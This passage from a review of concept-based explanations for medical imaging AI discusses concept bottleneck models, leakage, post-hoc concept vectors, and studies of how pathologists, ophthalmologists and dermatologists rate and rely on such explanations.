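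Some bottlenecks avoid the loss of accuracy because of leakage, in which concept scores carry information about something other than the named concepts. Suppose a bottleneck for knees has "bone spurs" as a concept but not joint narrowing, although narrowing affects the grade. Training the network to predict the grade rewards it for passing on information about narrowing in any way it can. It might give spurs a score of 0.7 when the joint space is normal and 0.9 when it is narrow. If the predicted grade is 10 times the score minus 6, the first knee gets 1 and the second gets 3. The radiologist sees "bone spurs: probably present" for both and can't tell that the difference between the scores reflects narrowing.

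Leakage also interferes with corrections. If the radiologist confirms the spurs by setting both scores to 1, both knees get a severity of 4. She is right about the spurs, but her correction erases the information about narrowing that was hidden in the scores, so both grades are too high. A similar effect may have contributed to the odd result for diabetic retinopathy, where correcting every wrong lesion slightly lowered the bottleneck's ordinary accuracy.

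The value of λ affects how easily this happens. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses a λ of 1 for the knee X-rays and 0.01 for photographs of birds, and warns that the results depend heavily on it. With a small λ, the penalty for a distorted concept score is small and can be outweighed by a better diagnosis. Developers can also round every score to 0 or 1 before the second step, which would give the two knees in the example identical scores. But a doubtful finding then counts as much as an obvious one, and the diagnosis loses whatever the leaked information contributed.

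### Concepts without individual labels

A vision-language model can reduce the need for labels by predicting whether an image shows a concept without being given any labelled examples (a zero-shot prediction). Nahiduzzaman and colleagues tested four such models. They also propose a form of supervision that needs less labelling, in which an expert states only how common each concept is in each class. For example, the expected frequency of an atypical pigment network in melanoma is 0.97. During training, the software replaces the missing labels with a random yes or no for every concept, drawn according to these frequencies. It also applies penalties to keep the average prediction in each class close to the stated frequency. The average prediction for an atypical pigment network in melanoma was 0.97 with the frequency penalties and 0.00 without them.

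These are the F1 scores for predicting the concepts:

| Source of the concept predictions | White blood cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| SigLIP | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| BioMedCLIP | 12.2% | 43.8% |
| ConceptCLIP | 26.3% | 39.3% |
| Class frequencies | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Full concept labels | 88.8% | 75.4% |

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues suggest that the vision-language models did badly because they were trained on too few medical images, but that can't be the full explanation. BioMedCLIP and ConceptCLIP are medical models, and both did worse on blood cells than the general-purpose CLIP. A bottleneck that takes its concept scores from one of these models would give clinicians a list of findings that is often wrong.

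The scores for class frequencies look much better, but they may partly reflect a circular explanation. A network could recognise the type of cell first and then list the features that type usually has. Its F1 score would be high wherever the features depend closely on the type, but its "reasons" would only restate the diagnosis. A dermatologist most needs an independent reading of the concepts in atypical cases, such as a melanoma without the usual pigment network. To rule out circularity, one could measure how well the network distinguishes images with a concept from images without it within a single class.

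Diagnostic performance was also mixed. With class frequencies instead of labels, the standard bottleneck reached an F1 score of 95.2% on blood cells but only 45.2% on melanoma, where V-IP reached 87.5%. For two larger collections, of skin lesions and chest X-rays, a language model supplied the frequencies. Both designs scored between 4 and 8 percentage points below the ordinary network on these collections, which have no concept labels for checking the explanations.

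### A hypergraph of concepts

*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps individual concept labels but requires them for only some of the images. Its model, HyperCBM, fills in the missing labels by averaging those of similar labelled images, giving closer images more weight. It also connects related concepts in a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join several items. Evidence for one finding can then influence the scores of others, as when a radiologist interprets a lesion's shape together with the tissue around it.

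The main test used 671 ultrasound scans of placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous condition in which the placenta attaches too deeply to the womb. The dataset covers three levels of severity and 45 concepts. With concept labels for 40% of the images, HyperCBM classified 78.8% of the test scans correctly, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary network. The test set was a fifth of the scans, so the difference is less than one scan. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that using concepts did not reduce accuracy here.

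However, the concept predictions are much less reliable than the diagnosis. Even with all the labels, the AUC was 92.5% for severity but only 71.5% for the concepts. On photographs of skin lesions, the concept AUC was 62.3%, despite a concept accuracy of 90.4%. Most of those concepts are rare, so a model can reach 90% accuracy by nearly always predicting "absent". A clinician who reads the predicted concepts one by one will therefore see many errors.

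Yang and colleagues tested whether the diagnosis depends on the concepts by setting every concept score above a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, the AUC for severity fell from 86.67% to 84.14%. With a threshold of 0.1, which removes nearly all the positive findings, it fell to 70.21%. They take this to confirm that the classifier relies strongly on the predicted concepts.

The fall shows that the scores matter, which the design more or less ensures. It doesn't show that they mean what their names say, because setting a score to zero also deletes any information that leaked into it. The AUC that remains is at least as interesting. HyperCBM kept more than half of its advantage over chance (50%) with almost all its findings switched off. Some of that could come from scores below 0.1. The design offers another route, however. HyperCBM builds on concept embeddings, which represent each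 concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score:

embedding = p · (list for "present") + (1 − p) · (list for "absent")

Here p is the concept score. The network computes both lists from the image, so when p is zero, the diagnosis step still receives the entire "absent" list, which can differ from scan to scan. Embeddings make it easier to keep the accuracy of an ordinary network, but they leave far more room for leakage than single scores do. In an example from Yang and colleagues, correcting the score for skin thickening correctly changed a breast lesion's diagnosis from benign to malignant. Because of the embeddings, corrections may not always work this well.

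### Debugging by changing concepts

A bottleneck can also be added to an already trained network. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) freeze the weights of a trained image classifier and use a linear formula to translate its activations into the space of BioMedCLIP. They then calculate concept scores in that space and train a new final layer to make the diagnosis.

When the new model misclassifies an image, Thapa and colleagues' software searches for the smallest change in the concepts that would correct the prediction. It ranks the concepts by how strongly each affects the score of the correct diagnosis. It then tries setting the first concept to 0 or 1, next all four combinations of the first two, and so on until the prediction changes. For example, setting "papillary projections" to 1 might change the prediction for an ovarian mass to malignant. An expert can judge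 whether the model missed a real finding or gave too much weight to an irrelevant one, such as text on the scan. Finally, the team retrains the last layer on the altered concept scores, paired with the correct diagnoses.

The gains were small. On 644 ovarian ultrasound images that differed from the training data, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, a gain of about eight images, and the AUC did not change. On the test set that was more like the training data, accuracy stayed at 85.0%, below the original classifier's 89.0%. On chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 57% to 59%.

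The procedure may explain why the gains are modest. The search stops when the last layer gives the correct diagnosis for the altered scores, so the layer already gets every retraining example right. Training on these examples mostly reinforces the rules it already has. If the layer wrongly treats text on the scan as a sign of cancer, the search may well switch that "finding" on to turn a missed cancer into a correct answer, and retraining would then strengthen the mistake. An expert could prevent this by removing such examples. The procedure is probably more useful for finding faults than for fixing them.

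### Splitting a decision exactly

Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, build a bottleneck whose contributions add up to the diagnosis with nothing left over. Their system reads the activations of a frozen foundation model at all 12 layers and learns 12 concepts at each, 144 in total. Each concept corresponds to a region of the image and has a presence g between 0 and 1. The score of diagnosis k is

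score_k = Σ g_u · W_uk + constant_k

where W_uk, which is never negative, is the weight of concept u for that diagnosis. As 144 contributions are too many to read, the system distributes the concepts over four to six axes, each of which contrasts two groups of diagnoses. Every concept's shares add up to one, so regrouping them changes nothing in the total. The result resembles a differential diagnosis, in which a doctor weighs the findings that separate one disease from another. With made-up numbers for a skin lesion and only two axes, it might look like this:

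| | Benign keratosis | Actinic keratosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Axis 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The model predicts benign keratosis by a margin of 0.5. Axis 1 is the reason for this prediction, and axis 2 counts against it. In the real system, it typically takes one to three axes to account for 80% of the evidence in favour of a diagnosis, compared with 15 to 27 individual concepts.

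The system averaged 86.1% accuracy over the seven classes of skin lesion, compared with 71.1% for a linear classifier on the last layer of the same foundation model. It also outperformed the other methods that Huang and colleagues tested on blood cells, bone marrow and chest X-rays. On chest X-rays, a post-hoc bottleneck came within about one point of the system, but 35% to 79% of the bottleneck's decision margin came from a remainder that no concept explained.

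The exact sum can help find and correct a fault in a classifier. Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training set and on 5% of the other lesions. When they moved the dot to the other lesions in the test images, accuracy fell to 58.1%. Most of the dot's evidence for melanoma was on one side of a single axis, which a vision-language model labelled "a green dot". Removing the axis raised accuracy to 78.0% without retraining. A network trained without the dots reached 84.9%, so the repair recovered about three quarters of the loss. This is a much clearer success than ACE had with its red square.

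The system also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. One axis for chest X-rays followed the beam's direction through the patient. Staff take front-to-back films at the bedside of sicker patients, so the direction is a clue to disease. The AUC was 0.88 where this clue suggested the right answer and 0.66 where it suggested the wrong one. Huang and colleagues left fixing this to future work. It may be harder than removing a dot, because the beam's direction also changes how large the heart looks.

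The sum does not guarantee that an axis has a clinical meaning. DDxBasis learns its concepts without labels, and vision-language models name the axes afterwards, so the numbers add up whether or not the names are right. A lesion's positions on the skin axes predicted which structures dermatologists had marked (AUC 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the diagnosis alone). This is some evidence that those axes have clinical meaning, but they are far from a reliable translation into clinical terms. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that blinded clinicians have not yet checked the names. The explanation is also exact only from the presence values onward. How the network decides that a concept is 0.8 present in a region is as hard to follow as in any other deep network.

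### Bottleneck or post-hoc attribution?

The methods differ in what they guarantee by design:

| Approach | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc concept vectors | The classifier and its accuracy stay the same | That the vector represents the named concept, or that the list is complete | Concept measures or examples for a small set of images |
| Concepts as extra tasks | Nothing about the diagnosis | That the diagnosis uses the concepts | Concept measures for the training images, and retraining |
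| Bottleneck with single scores | The diagnosis depends on the image only through the scores | That the scores contain only the named concepts | Concept labels, and sometimes accuracy |
| Bottleneck with embeddings | The diagnosis depends on the image only through the embeddings | That changing a score removes the concept | Concept labels, and more room for leakage |
| DDxBasis | The contributions add up to the diagnosis | That the axes have clinical meaning | Training a new model, and naming its axes |

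Neither a concept vector nor a bottleneck can guarantee that a number labelled "nuclear area" measures only nuclear area. This problem is called entanglement in post-hoc vectors and leakage in bottlenecks. A bad vector makes the explanation wrong but leaves the diagnosis unchanged, while a bad concept score in a bottleneck can change the diagnosis. If a concept is missing, post-hoc attribution leaves it out of the explanation, whereas a bottleneck either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in its other concept scores.

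For a classifier already in use, post-hoc attribution is the natural choice, because the hospital has presumably tested that classifier and would have to test it again after pruning or retraining. A plug-in bottleneck like the one from Thapa and colleagues leaves the original network frozen, but it explains the diagnoses made by its own final layer, not the original classifier's. Its accuracy on familiar ultrasound images was four percentage points lower than the original classifier's, so the two must have disagreed on at least 4% of them. If the hospital kept the original diagnosis and took the reasons from the plug-in, some patients would get reasons for a different diagnosis from the one they received.

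A bottleneck makes more sense for a new classifier in a field where specialists agree on a short list of findings and already record them, as radiologists do for osteoarthritis of the knee. It is also the better choice if clinicians are meant to correct the software, since a concept vector gives them nothing to overwrite. It would be hard to justify for tumour patches, because it would base the whole diagnosis on the four usable nuclear measures, which probably leave out much of what the network detects.

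## What do clinicians say about concept explanations?

The papers that introduced regression concept vectors for tissue and retinal images did not measure whether clinicians found the explanations useful. Ophthalmologists helped choose the measures of blood vessels, and the measures of cell nuclei came from a grading system that pathologists use, but neither study reports asking clinicians to rate the finished scores. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani and colleagues left user evaluation to future work.

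Graziani later made a stronger claim in Computer Vision News (2022), writing that regression concept vectors and a sharpened kind of heatmap had made explanations easier for physicians to understand. The heatmap was tested with only five experts.

Studies of clinicians' opinions provide evidence of widely varying strength. When a few experts agree that the nuclei highlighted by an explanation look right, they may only be recognising what they expected to see. Their ratings are stronger evidence if they also rate another explanation, or the diagnosis without an explanation, and stronger still if they don't know which is which. The hardest test is to ask clinicians what an explanation means and check their answers.

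### Searching for similar tissue

In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) let pathologists use concept vectors to steer SMILY, a search engine for tissue images. A pathologist who is unsure of a diagnosis gives SMILY an image, and it shows about 15 similar images from past patients, with their diagnoses. A network turns each image into 128 numbers (its embedding), and SMILY looks for the embeddings closest to that of the pathologist's image.

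Three pathologists helped to design the tool over several months. They wanted to control what counted as similar, because an image can look similar without being relevant to the diagnosis. SMILY therefore lets the user crop the image to one region, mark the best results to get more like them, or move a slider for a concept such as fused glands. For the sliders, two pathologists labelled the concepts in 100 images, and the researchers fitted a concept activation vector (CAV) to each concept. Moving a slider to +0.5 changes the search to

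new query = embedding of the image + 0.5 · v

where v is the CAV. Early users expected that less of "fused glands" would bring up separate glands, but sometimes it brought up tissue with no glands at all. The comparison images had only lacked fused glands, so the researchers refitted the vector with images of the opposite concept.

They then tested the sliders on four concepts, with ten images for each. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from a slider rated from 1 to 7 how much of the concept they could see. The average rating was 5.4 with the slider and 2.6 without it, and the slider's results showed more of the concept in 99% of cases. Marking good examples raised the rating less, from 2.8 to 4.6.

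Another pathologist, who wasn't told the names of the concepts, tried to identify them from the results and got most of them right. For fused glands, however, the pathologist also named three other features, two of which tend to occur with fused glands. This is a sign that the concepts are entangled. The test required only one pathologist and a set of pictures, and anyone who has fitted a vector to nuclear area could run it by showing a pathologist the patches that score highest along that vector.

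### What twelve pathologists thought

The main study compared SMILY with a plain search that only listed the most similar images in order. Twelve pathologists, with an average of almost ten years' experience, each examined six images of prostate tissue on which other pathologists had disagreed. They used SMILY for three images and the plain search for the other three. These are their average ratings from 1 to 7:

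| Rating | SMILY | Plain search | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.025 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.034 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 6.0 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 5.8 | 2.6 | below 0.001 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.003 |
| Would use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 | 0.001 |

Cai and colleagues found that all 12 participants preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". Frustration did not differ. There was also no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy, though they note that only a full clinical trial could detect a small one.

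The results for usefulness and effort, which participants rated after each case, are the least certain. With seven ratings, including frustration, a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007, and neither result meets it. The larger differences come from the questionnaire at the end. The researchers called the two systems "Version A" and "Version B", but participants could easily guess which was new because only one had sliders and several other tools. Some of the enthusiasm may have been politeness.

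SMILY offered all its tools at once, so the study also can't show how much the concept sliders contributed, though the activity logs and interviews provide some evidence. A round of adjustments with a slider took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for marking examples. Pathologists found the sliders particularly helpful for borderline cases. For example, the extent of gland fusion helps to separate Gleason pattern 3 from pattern 4, so pathologists could move the gland fusion slider up and down to see which diagnoses past patients had received. They asked for more concepts, such as dividing cells and prominent nucleoli (small dense bodies inside the nucleus).

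The pathologists also had some complaints. At its highest setting, the fused glands slider sometimes returned harmless stroma, whose small dots look like heavily fused glands. One pathologist worried about pushing the sliders until the results matched their own interpretation. Cai and colleagues also warn that pathologists might search only for evidence that supports what they already believe.

### Why a search is not an explanation

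SMILY's concept vectors change which past cases the pathologist sees. It doesn't make a diagnosis, so she draws her own conclusions from those cases. If the vector for fused glands is wrong, she can see that the pictures are wrong, as happened with the stroma. The error is harder to see when concept vectors are used to explain a tumour score, because a number labelled "nuclear area" looks the same whether the vector is right or wrong.

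The study is therefore good evidence that pathologists like working with named features. It is much weaker evidence that they would like a list of conceptual sensitivities, and it provides no evidence that such a list would be faithful. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) says it is still unclear how pathologists could use concept attributions effectively during diagnosis, when the stakes are high and time is short.

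The pathologists also valued seeing similar past cases, but the intensive care and emergency doctors in Toronto had little interest in them. Pathologists already consult textbooks and colleagues about difficult slides, and a search engine for similar cases fits into that routine.

### Five experts and a sharper heatmap

Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology*, asked experts to judge explanations of an actual tumour classifier. Their method, Sharp-LIME, divides a patch into its nuclei and nine squares of background. It blacks out random combinations of these pieces 200 times, then fits a ridge regression to the classifier's outputs to give each piece a weight. The result is still a heatmap, so it is only partly a concept explanation.

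Five experts in digital pathology, all with experience of neural networks, compared Sharp-LIME with ordinary LIME and Grad-CAM on a few images. Three of the five found Sharp-LIME the easiest to understand. Two said that such explanations increased their confidence in the model. The experts generally used heatmaps to understand a model better, especially when its prediction differed from their own judgment. The Toronto doctors also most wanted an explanation in that situation.

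This is weak evidence. If each expert had picked one of the three methods at random, there would have been about a 21% chance that at least three of them picked Sharp-LIME. The paper also doesn't mention hiding the names of the methods from the experts. Graziani and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of experts is a limitation, and they leave measuring confidence and satisfaction to future studies.

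The experts' approval is also weak evidence that the heatmaps are reliable. When the researchers reran Sharp-LIME from different random starting points, the rankings of the pieces had an average correlation of only 0.18, where 1 would mean the same order every time. That is better than ordinary LIME's 0.015, but an expert who liked one heatmap might have seen a rather different one on the next run. The runs agreed more often on the most important piece, with an agreement of 0.62 for Sharp-LIME and 0.38 for ordinary LIME.

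Another problem with asking pathologists whether a heatmap looks right is that they may approve it because it matches what they expect. Sharp-LIME, for example, gave tumour nuclei higher weights than other nuclei or the background, as any pathologist would expect. *Decoding pathology*, a review of computational pathology, warns that evaluations of saliency maps are prone to this confirmation bias.

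### Seven kinds of explanation

*The Explainability Paradox* (2022), by Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, asked about a wider range of explanations, including concept attribution. The questionnaire that Evans published in *xai-in-digital-pathology* uses software for Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. The software classifies cells as positive or negative for the protein. Participants saw seven explanations of its results:

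| Type | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Saliency map, one cell | The pixels that mattered most for that cell |
| Saliency map, whole region | The pixels that mattered most for all positive cells |
| Concept attribution | The features that mattered most for positive cells |
| Prototypes | Typical positive and negative cells |
| Counterfactuals, one axis | Generated cells that change gradually from positive to negative |
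| Counterfactuals, two axes | Generated cells that vary in two ways at once |
| Trust scores | The cells about which the software was least certain |

Four questions about each example covered how intelligible, informative and valuable it was. In interviews, pathologists clearly preferred visual explanations. This is a problem for concept attribution, which is usually presented as a table or bar chart of scores. An analyst could replace the bar for nuclear area with a row of patches sorted by nuclear area, which would be closer to the sliders that pathologists liked in SMILY.

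The questionnaire tested ways of presenting an explanation more than the methods themselves. Evans and colleagues computed a real Grad-CAM heatmap, but they mocked up the generated cells with morphing software and made the other graphics, including the concept attribution, in an image editor. Real concept attributions can have badly fitted concept vectors and can change from layer to layer, so the mock-up's ratings are probably an upper limit for them.

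In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) used real explanations, but only heatmaps. All 15 pathologists at the University Hospital of Augsburg rated and ranked five methods for a network that assigns Gleason patterns, answering questions about the methods in random order. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, did best, and most participants found both the network and the explanations helpful.

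Manz and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can improve acceptance. But every participant saw the heatmaps, so the study can't show how much the same pathologists would have accepted the network without them. The participants also worked at the hospital that had developed the tool. Since pathologists approve of heatmaps too, a favourable rating of a concept explanation doesn't mean much unless the same people have also rated a heatmap.

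### Explanations in pathologists' own words

Pathologists can also define the explanations from the start. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 pathologists from ten countries, with a median of 15 years' experience. One drafted a list of terms for the tissue patterns behind each Gleason pattern, and a panel of nine revised it. Then 47 pathologists used the terms to mark 1,015 images of prostate tissue, with three marking each image.

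The resulting model, GleasonXAI, works much like a concept bottleneck. It outlines features such as single cells or comedonecrosis, each of which belongs to a Gleason pattern. Its outlines of the Gleason patterns matched the pathologists' slightly better than those of a model trained directly on the patterns, with a Dice score (a measure of overlap) of 0.713 compared with 0.691.

Pathologists often disagree about these features, so Mittmann and colleagues trained the model on the distribution of their opinions. If two of three pathologists mark an area as one feature and the third marks it as another, the training label is two thirds the first feature and one third the second. The model's output can then show a clinician that her colleagues would probably disagree, whereas a single answer would hide the disagreement. This approach also means nobody has to decide whose version of a concept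 is correct.

The pathologists contributed the vocabulary and the training labels, which is different from judging the explanations. Their agreement on Gleason patterns ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 1.00 between groups of annotators. These figures may overstate their agreement, because the pathologists could see a Gleason score for each image while they worked. They were free to disagree with the score, but some of their descriptions may justify a grade they already knew. At least one of the more detailed terms in the agreed vocabulary appears in none of the final outlines, so agreeing on a term doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

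*Concept Driven Explainability Methods for AI in Medical Diagnostics* (2025) also starts from how experts reason. It adds two kinds of concept explanation to an existing design framework. One shows how well the model's concepts match those of medical professionals, and the other shows how important each concept is to the prediction. Initial expert testing was positive, but the paper describes the results as preliminary.

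### Evidence from other specialties

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of clinicians' evaluations. It found 51 studies published up to November 2025. Thirty-seven tested heatmaps or other attribution methods, and only six tested concept-based explanations. The median study had ten participants.

In the largest of the six studies, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used an ultrasound system for pregnancy scans. Its explanations identified anatomical landmarks and problems with image quality, and the clinicians judged them useful in about three quarters of cases. In a much smaller study, five gastroenterologists found concept-based explanations more clinically relevant than gradient-based ones. In a third study, with six clinicians, explanations based on concept scores and typical examples made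 participants more confident in the model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues emphasize three studies of prostate MRI. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly for understanding, trust and usefulness, mainly because the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places. In a second, heatmaps did not improve the detection of lesions. In the third, seven radiologists responded well to concept explanations. The reviewers infer that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one.

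That may be true, but these studies differed in more than the type of explanation. The concept explanations for prostate MRI and the sliders in SMILY were both interactive. Radiologists and pathologists may have liked being able to change something, whether or not it had a clinical name. To separate the effect of interactivity from the effect of concepts, researchers could compare interactive concepts with fixed concepts and with an interactive heatmap.

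The reviewers also graded the studies for risk of bias. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, including the gastroenterology study and the one with seven radiologists. They rated only eight studies in the review as low risk, and of these only the ultrasound study was concept-based.

Clinicians' ratings of explanations are usually favourable, whatever the method. These are the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly:

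| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference between methods | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If 20 out of 22 studies find that clinicians consider an explanation useful, another positive result hardly helps anyone choose between methods. In the largest survey, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for understanding and trust. Publication bias may partly explain the positive results, since developers have little reason to publish a study in which clinicians disliked their tool.

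More detailed explanations don't always help clinicians. In one of the low-risk studies, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. The extra detail made the system harder to understand and did not increase trust. These explanations were confidence scores and maps of the tumour's location, but a concept explanation with six vessel measures and a sensitivity for each could have the same problem.

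### Pathologists and ophthalmologists

Pathologists and ophthalmologists both seem to think of disease as a continuum. Pathologists used the SMILY sliders to place a case between two Gleason patterns, and the ophthalmologists in the study of retinopathy of prematurity (ROP) sketched vessels that became steadily more tortuous. Continuous concept measures suit this way of thinking better than yes-or-no findings.

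Differences between pathologists and ophthalmologists are harder to identify because researchers have asked the two groups different questions. Pathologists have rated search tools, heatmaps and mock-ups. The best evidence from ophthalmologists is a test of understanding, which Ud Din and colleagues grade as low risk. Twenty-seven ophthalmologists rated how well they understood six types of output from explanation methods, and then had to demonstrate their understanding. It varied between the types, and they often overestimated it.

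Among the methods in that study, the review lists saliency maps and influence functions (which trace a prediction to the training images that influenced it), but no concept method. The concept studies it discusses in detail come from obstetrics, gastroenterology and radiology. It is therefore an open question whether ophthalmologists would understand a concept explanation of an ROP diagnosis, and how they would rate it.

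Their overconfidence matters for concept explanations because conceptual sensitivity is easy to misread as a description of the eye. An ophthalmologist could rate a display of sensitivities as clear and still misunderstand it. A simple test would be to show her an eye with straight vessels and a positive sensitivity to tortuosity, and ask whether twisted vessels were the reason for the diagnosis.

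## Do concept explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Researchers use reader studies to test whether explanations improve diagnoses. Clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images under different conditions, and the researchers compare their answers with a reference such as a biopsy.

Not every study of accuracy measures how explanations affect it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes one that asked doctors, "Did the tool improve your accuracy in grading splenic injuries?" Their answers are opinions and may be wrong. Another study in the review measured readers' accuracy before and after they had AI support, but this comparison can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction it comes with.

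### Separating the explanation from the prediction

To separate the two, the same clinicians have to diagnose the same images under three conditions. Suppose these are the results:

| Condition | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No aid | 70% |
| Prediction alone | 80% |
| Prediction with explanation | 80% |

Researchers who left out the prediction-only condition would report that explainable AI raised accuracy by ten points. The whole system did raise accuracy by that much, but the explanation contributed nothing. If clinicians had scored 85% with the prediction alone, the explanation would have lowered their accuracy, yet the comparison with no aid would still show the same gain.

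Testing the same clinicians on the same images in every condition keeps differences in skill and image difficulty from affecting the comparison, but clinicians then see each image several times. Researchers can leave a gap of some weeks so that clinicians forget the images. They can also give some clinicians the explanation before the prediction alone, because if everyone gets the explanation last, improvement from practice looks like an effect of the explanation.

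Even this design tests the explanation only as a whole. To test whether the concepts matter, researchers would need another condition that outlines the same image regions without naming anything in them.

### Right and wrong predictions

Two conditions can have the same accuracy and still differ in a way that matters to patients. In the invented study, suppose that there are only two possible diagnoses and that the system is right in 80 of 100 cases:

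| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that clinicians accept | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions that clinicians accept | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct diagnoses | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With the explanation, clinicians accept more of everything. They gain four correct diagnoses by overruling the system less often when it is right, and lose four by overruling it less often when it is wrong. In general,

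reader's accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − w)

where a is the system's accuracy, r is the share of its right predictions that the reader accepts, and w is the share of its wrong predictions that the reader accepts. Appropriate reliance means a high r and a low w. A high w is over-reliance and a low r is under-reliance. The difference between r and w shows how well readers can tell the system's good predictions from its bad ones. In the example, it falls from 30 points to 15 when clinicians see the explanation, although their accuracy doesn't change.

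### The plus disease reader study

In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues (2026) had two ophthalmologists grade 30 photographs of infants' retinas without seeing the deep networks' predictions or any explanations. The researchers made heatmaps with Grad-CAM and LIME, neither of which names a clinical concept, and inspected examples themselves. The study therefore can't show whether predictions or explanations help ophthalmologists.

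The study tested whether a single photograph contains enough information to recognise plus disease. Each photograph's label came from a diagnosis based on a whole set of photographs. Of the 18 photographs labelled plus, one ophthalmologist graded 14 as healthy and the other 17. They were confident in these grades, with averages of 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5. Each also gave the same grade both times to all ten photographs they saw twice, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

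The ophthalmologists gave the same grade to 26 of the 30 photographs, and that grade was always "healthy". Because both chose "healthy" so often, chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement, and the kappa was only 0.16.

One of the networks predicted plus disease for 13 of the 26 photographs that both ophthalmologists graded as healthy. Suppose an explanation attributed these predictions to tortuous vessels and persuaded the ophthalmologists to accept them. Each photograph labeled plus would then raise their measured accuracy, even if it showed no tortuous vessels. A study with inherited labels could therefore score a misleading explanation as helpful. Kian Ara and colleagues recommend that clinical systems combine several images from both eyes, and a reader study could do the same.

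### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

The studies of tumour and retinopathy classifiers described so far did not compare clinicians' diagnoses with and without a concept explanation of the same prediction. The nearest evidence comes from dermatology, but most explanations there have been images. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* counts 26 papers on explanations for skin cancer tools, of which 17 used images and only eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

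Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a system that works much like a concept bottleneck. It detects features from a list that dermatologists approved, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and predicts melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. Otherwise it predicts a nevus, a harmless mole. The system was trained on 3,611 images in which fourteen dermatologists had marked the features.

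The system lists the features it found, outlines the relevant regions and labels the evidence for each feature as strong or weak. The outlines come from Grad-CAM, so the explanation combines concepts with a simplified heatmap.

In the trial, 116 clinicians diagnosed 15 images each, under all three conditions and with at least two weeks between them. Half the lesions were melanomas. These were the results:

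| | No aid | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

This pattern is close to the invented 70, 80 and 80. Showing clinicians the prediction raised accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). A reader who compared only the first and last columns would have credited "explainable AI" with seven points.

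All the clinicians completed the conditions in the same order, so practice may have contributed to both increases. In the first phase, they also had to choose features from the list and mark them on each image, which may have taught them something about the task.

### Did the clinicians rely on the system appropriately?

The explanation caused a small but statistically significant increase in how often clinicians agreed with the system. Agreement with wrong predictions also rose, by 4.8 points, but the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the explanation caused over-reliance, though a considerable increase remains possible.

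Chanda and colleagues don't report how often clinicians agreed with right predictions, but we can estimate it from their other figures. The system's balanced accuracy was 81%. If that also held for the images in the trial, clinicians accepted about 80% of its right predictions without the explanation and 82% with it. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions would then have fallen from about 17 percentage points to 14. These estimates are rough, but they give no sign that the explanation helped clinicians recognise the system's mistakes.

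With the prediction alone, clinicians lost about 16 points of accuracy by rejecting right predictions and 12 by accepting wrong ones, so over-reliance was not the only problem. A better explanation could have helped them accept more right predictions and reject more wrong ones. They would have scored higher by always accepting the system's answer, though one test set is not enough reason for a hospital to adopt that rule.

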